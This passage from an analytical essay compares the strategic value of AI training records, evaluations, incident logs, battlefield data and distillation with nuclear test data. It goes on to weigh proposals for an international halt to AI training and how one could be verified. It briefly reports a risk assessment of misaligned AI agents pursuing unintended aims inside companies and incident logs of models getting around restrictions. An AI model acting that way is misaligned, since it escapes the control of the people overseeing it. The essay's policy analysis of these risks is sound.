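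Outsiders can't check how much the missing evidence would have helped a competitor, and companies have reasons to be too secretive. METR also wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine them. A rival that stole the evidence might therefore misinterpret it, like a foreign designer who has a stolen weapon code but no record of why its developers adjusted it.

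Weapon scientists can't repeat a 1992 test while the moratorium lasts, but a rival AI developer can repeat a training experiment, often at a much lower cost. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two thirds each year. At that rate, a model that took $100 million worth of computing would take about $3.7 million worth three years later, even if chips got no cheaper.

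More computing power helps researchers analyse old training records, but it also makes the records less valuable by letting researchers rerun the experiments. Records from small models may become less useful as models grow, since an idea that failed in a small model might work in a larger one. Records of failures are probably the hardest for a competitor to replace, because companies have little reason to publish them and competitors can't work them out from a finished model.

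### Evaluations

An AI evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. Developers keep some evaluation questions private because a model that has trained on them may score well without having the ability they are meant to measure. A leak can therefore ruin an evaluation. If a spy copies the record of an underground nuclear explosion, the United States loses some secrecy, but the measurement is as accurate as before.

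Evaluations also become less useful as models improve. In January 2025 Phan and colleagues published *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very difficult questions from many fields, and the best model scored 8 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Fable 5.2 model scored 74.2 per cent. The newer model used tools, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but it took less than two years for a model to answer most of the questions correctly.

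An exam becomes worse at separating models well before any of them answers every question correctly. If one question in ten has a wrong official answer, even a perfect model scores only about 90 per cent. Two models that fail 30 and 15 per cent of the sound questions will then score 63 and 76.5 per cent, while two later models that fail 2 and 1 per cent will score 88.2 and 89.1. The better model in each pair makes half as many mistakes on the sound questions, but the gap in scores shrinks from 13.5 points to 0.9. With 1,000 questions, chance alone can move a score by about that much.

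A yield measured in 1985 doesn't wear out in this way, although it becomes less relevant if engineers change the warhead. But AI developers can replace a worn-out evaluation without ending a moratorium, as long as they have experts to write good questions. If they have kept their old models, they can also run the new questions on them, whereas nobody can take new measurements of a device that exploded in 1985.

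### Incident logs and user conversations

An incident log records what went wrong when people used a model, for example when the model got around a restriction. These logs resemble the nuclear laboratories' records of failures and surprises. Developers can imitate some incidents in experiments, but only kinds that someone has already thought of.

Developers may be more willing to share information about safety than about progress. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the danger from misaligned AI agents inside those companies. These are models that carry out tasks on their own and pursue aims their developers did not intend. METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The November review of Anthropic went very differently, but it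 examined how fast the company was progressing, and that information is more useful to a competitor.

Conversations with users show what people want from a model and where it fails. Developers can learn from these conversations if their terms of service and privacy law allow it. A rival can't easily get the same conversations, but it can attract its own users. Unlike the American test archive, these records keep growing, so a company that loses its users also loses much of the advantage.

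### Ukraine's battlefield data

Military AI needs examples of real weapons and soldiers, and Ukraine has been recording them throughout its war with Russia. *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that thousands of cameras and infrared sensors have captured tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones. Ukraine's defence ministry says that systems trained on the data analyse more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help identify about 70 per cent of enemy targets in real time. The 70 per cent figure does not measure how often the systems mistake something else for a target.

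Ukrainian companies were the first to get organised access to Ukraine's battlefield data. *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (Gosselin-Malo, 2026) describes the Dataroom, a secure system involving the American software company Palantir, where Ukrainian defence companies can train and check their algorithms. More than 100 of them had access by 11 June, according to *Ukraine Gives Vetted Defense Developers Battlefield Data Through Palantir Software* (EconoTimes, 2026). The public announcements do not set out each party's rights over the data.

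On 24 August 2026 Britain became the first foreign partner with access to a second platform, Avengers AI Labs. Livingstone (2026) reported in *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that Ukraine opened it to British companies a month later. According to Mukhina (2026) in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*, up to 12 of them can train models on 5 million frames, but the data must stay in Ukraine's protected system.

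Britain's access is not exclusive if we count all footage of the war. In June, *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026) reported that the American company Enabled Intelligence would train AI on 500,000 hours of it. At 30 frames a second, 5 million frames would make only about 46 hours of video. Their value presumably comes more from careful selection and labelling than from quantity.

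Like the 1958 nuclear agreement between the United States and Britain, the Avengers arrangement gives an ally results that it could not easily produce itself. Ukraine keeps the raw data, but a model trained on them retains some of the information they contain. If British companies can take their trained models home, they will take some of that information too, much as a weapon code calibrated to American tests contains some of those tests' results.

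The Russian defence ministry has also built a platform to give drone developers access to combat data, and more than 40 organisations have joined, according to *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Ukraine's data therefore give it an advantage over countries at peace but not an obvious one over Russia. The data probably also become outdated much faster than nuclear test data, because both armies keep changing their drones, jamming and camouflage.

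### How these assets compare with test data

The table shows how easily someone could recreate or copy each asset, and how long it is likely to remain useful.

| Asset | Cost of recreating it | Legal bar | Ageing | Copying | Need for experienced people | Effect of more computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test data | Very high | Moratoria, and a treaty not yet in force | Slow | Difficult because of secrecy | High | Raises value through better simulation |
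| Training records | High at first, then falling | No general ban | Often a few years | Easy with access | High | Mixed, since experiments are easier to repeat |
| Private evaluations | Low to moderate | Usually none | Often under two years | Easy, but a leak can ruin them | Moderate | Lowers value if it produces better models |
| Incident logs | High for unexpected incidents | Privacy and security rules | Varies with the fault | Easy with access | High | Raises value if AI can find patterns |
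| User conversations | High without many users | Privacy law and contracts | Fast, but users supply more | Easy with access | Low | Raises value by allowing more training |
| Combat data | Very high without a war | Laws on war and secrecy | Fast | Easy unless locked in | Moderate | Raises value by allowing larger models |

The testing moratorium bars the experiments that would replace nuclear test data, but no similar bar applies to AI developers' experiments. A legal limit on large training runs would prevent developers from repeating some of their old experiments, making their training records more like nuclear test data.

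AI researchers also move between companies more freely than weapon designers move between countries, so AI companies can acquire a competitor's tacit knowledge more easily. A company that protects its files may still lose some of its advantage when an employee leaves.

### Distillation

Competitors can learn from an AI model without seeing any of its developer's records. In distillation, a developer collects answers from a strong model and uses them to train another. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found that distillation had spread from academic experiments to mainstream industry.

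Even a few thousand answers from one model can be useful for training another, a method called distillation. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. They translated the answers with a second OpenAI model, assembled 10,750 examples in two languages and trained a large model from the Chinese company Alibaba on them. The group warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

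Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competitors. In September 2026 American agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. An American official told Reuters that the US government sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

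Both sides have an interest in their answer, since Washington wants support for tighter restrictions and people close to Chinese developers may want credit for their engineering. The documents Reuters reviewed show that many developers use distillation, but not how good their models would have been without it. Chinese military researchers have also trained defence systems on answers from OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to an earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

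Gibbons quotes two experts who say that nothing in the nuclear field is comparable to the public release of a widely usable AI capability. A competitor can learn about a commercial AI model by querying it repeatedly, whereas a foreign weapons designer can learn very little from a warhead in a silo.

The nearest nuclear equivalent to distillation is probably the theft of a tested design, which also saves a country from some dead ends. According to AsiaOne, distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips. A country that depended on it could stay close behind the leader but would find it hard to get ahead. If the leader stopped releasing better models, this source of progress would eventually run out.

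### Proposals to halt AI training

The idea of restraining AI development gained prominent supporters in 2026. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, uses "capability restraint" to mean the ability to steer and hold back AI capabilities when safety requires it. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on 12 September the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development, even if it reduced growth. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the agreement would be harder to put into practice.

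Some proposals go much further than a slower pace. Eleven days after the laboratories' announcement, American lawmakers including Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Superintelligence would be AI much smarter than people at every intellectual task.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted an international agreement, which the United States and China would lead, to prevent premature superintelligence, which it believes could cause human extinction. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the draft as a successor to the agreements against nuclear proliferation. In a talk about the proposal, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, the speaker also cites limits on nuclear testing as a precedent.

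The draft, which Scher and colleagues published in November 2025, is much broader than the CTBT.

| | CTBT | MIRI's draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Main ban | Any nuclear explosion | Training runs above 10²⁴ operations |
| Smaller experiments | Subcritical experiments allowed | Free below 10²² operations, approved and monitored from there to 10²⁴ |
| Research | Simulation and laboratory work allowed | No research that advances towards superintelligence or makes checking harder |
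| What states already have | Warheads allowed | Use of current, safe AI allowed |
| Duration | No end date | Until development is no longer catastrophically dangerous |

Some existing models exceed the draft's upper limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using such models, but nobody could start another training run that large. The draft would also allow specialised uses such as self-driving cars.

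### Whether a halt would preserve a lead

Unlike supporters of the lock-in argument, Scher and colleagues expect the United States to lose its lead under a halt. They think the danger of superintelligence is great enough to justify one anyway.

They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped without making others comply, the next country might take a couple of years to catch up. An AI lead would therefore survive a one-sided pause for only months, whereas the American lead in test data has lasted for decades. In the pseudonymous forum post *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, josefely (2026) also argues that a one-sided slowdown would fail.

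A halt that everyone obeyed might preserve more of the American advantage. Suppose American developers can train a certain model with 10²⁴ operations, while Chinese developers, whose methods are a year behind, need 3 × 10²⁴. Only the Americans could train it under the draft's limit. Chinese developers also couldn't run the large experiments that might teach them the missing methods, so American training records would be about as hard to replace as nuclear test data.

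However, the draft would have inspectors check that training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations used only approved methods, such as those on a list. If an American company's best method was secret, inspectors couldn't approve it without learning about it, and a public list would reveal it to everyone. The company would have to disclose the method or stop using it. Inspection could therefore take away much of the advantage the limit created.

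Distillation would be another way for laggards to catch up, depending on how the rules counted operations. Training usually takes about six operations for each of a model's internal numbers and each token, or piece of text. Suppose the examples in the Shanghai project averaged 2,000 tokens and the researchers trained the model on all 10,750 of them three times. Alibaba's model has 72 billion internal numbers, so this would take about 2.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than 1/300 of the level at which monitoring would begin.

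The answer changes if inspectors also count the operations that Alibaba used to train the original model. Alibaba said it had used up to 18 trillion tokens for that series, which implies about 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations, well above the limit. A rule that left out the original training would let laggards go on learning from the leaders' existing models. Hardly anyone could improve a large existing model if that training counted, and the leader's advantage would last longer.

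### Whether existing models could keep doing research

Unlike a warhead, an AI model can help design a better successor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer added eight times as much code a day to its software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, largely because Claude wrote much of it. Anthropic acknowledges that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

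In its November assessment, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to help from AI.

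Under a halt, developers could keep the models that provide this help but would lose the large experiments they need to test new ideas. Weapon designers are in a similar position, since they can improve their simulations but can't check the results with a nuclear explosion. AI developers would still be better off in one way, because a small training run is a small version of a large one, whereas a subcritical experiment is not a small version of a nuclear explosion.

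This helps explain why MIRI's draft restricts research as well as training. Scher and colleagues warn that if an existing model could automate much of AI development, governments would also have to control how people run models, which would require more invasive checks. METR estimated that models gave substantial help to human researchers, who were still working with them. But the estimate suggests that in the year after the draft appeared, AI moved closer to the point where a ban on training would no longer be enough.

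A halt to AI development that didn't limit the use of existing models could even widen the leader's advantage, because the country with the best models would have the best help with any research that remained legal. China could then object to American AI models, as India objected in 1996 to laboratory work on nuclear weapons.

### Whether laggards would accept

The history of test bans suggests that a country behind in AI would try to finish its most useful experiments before a halt began, as China did before the CTBT. Leading companies would have the same incentive. If governments spent two years negotiating a limit, developers might race unusually fast during that time.

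China might still prefer a halt if it expected the gap to grow. When American models speed up American research, continued competition may favour the leader, whereas Eisenhower's advisers expected continued nuclear testing to favour the country that was behind. A country only six months behind also gives up less by stopping than one that has barely begun. But if Chinese leaders thought they could soon overtake the United States, they would have little reason to accept a halt.

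Governments could offer countries that are behind something in return. The speaker presenting MIRI's proposal describes the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let countries without nuclear weapons still use nuclear power. Scher and colleagues similarly suggest offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and sanctioning countries that refuse. As of mid-2025, they thought neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt.

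Americans have since become more supportive of a slowdown, at least in principle. An October 2026 poll quoted by josefely found that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast. Governments may also become more or less willing to slow down after an agreement begins. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, argues that reciprocity helped Cold War rivals agree to reduce their weapons and could reduce unsafe practices in AI. It also notes that several nuclear agreements have since collapsed, and counts Russia's retreat from the CTBT among the losses.

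### How governments could check a halt

Training a leading model requires thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and come from few suppliers. MIRI's draft would have governments find existing chips, track new ones and monitor how their owners use them. It would forbid anyone to keep more computing power outside monitored facilities than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

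If each of those chips performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would reach the draft's lower limit of 10²² operations in about a week and 10²⁴ in about two years. A small hidden cluster could therefore run many useful experiments but would struggle to train a very large model. Similarly, a state might hide a very small nuclear test more easily than a full-scale one.

The main difficulty is that training methods improve. If training a given ability takes a third as many operations each year as the year before, a limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three to give the same protection. Scher and colleagues restrict research partly for this reason. Nuclear monitors don't face this problem to the same extent, because an explosion of a given size shakes the ground as much in 2026 as it did in 1996.

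Research is also harder to observe than training. *Why I think a global AI pause almost certainly won't happen*, a 2026 forum post, says that nuclear tests are nearly impossible to hide, while better algorithms leave no physical trace. The dispute over the alleged Chinese test of June 2020 shows that very small nuclear tests can be hard to identify, but even a small explosion produces a signal that a seismometer can record, unlike an idea on a researcher's computer. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to detect such research, which they think is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

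Experts disagree about whether limiting AI development would be harder than nuclear arms control. One expert said in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) that getting companies and countries to slow down could be even harder than negotiating Cold War treaties. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can impose constraints on leading developers that independent auditors could verify. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) concludes that, with some preparation, the main foreseeable problems of checking chips would be ones that nuclear inspectors have managed before.

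One of those problems is spying. Chip owners may refuse inspections that could expose their data and software, and Scher and colleagues accept that checking their agreement might leak sensitive information. A seismic station in Kazakhstan can detect a Chinese explosion without revealing how the warhead works, but an inspector confirming that a training run uses only approved methods would need to know a good deal about those methods.

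The 2023 study also found that all the strongest nuclear monitoring systems grew out of weaker ones, and it recommended building a basic system for AI that governments could later expand. The CTBT's monitoring system is still unfinished after thirty years, which suggests that governments should start building one for AI well before they need it.
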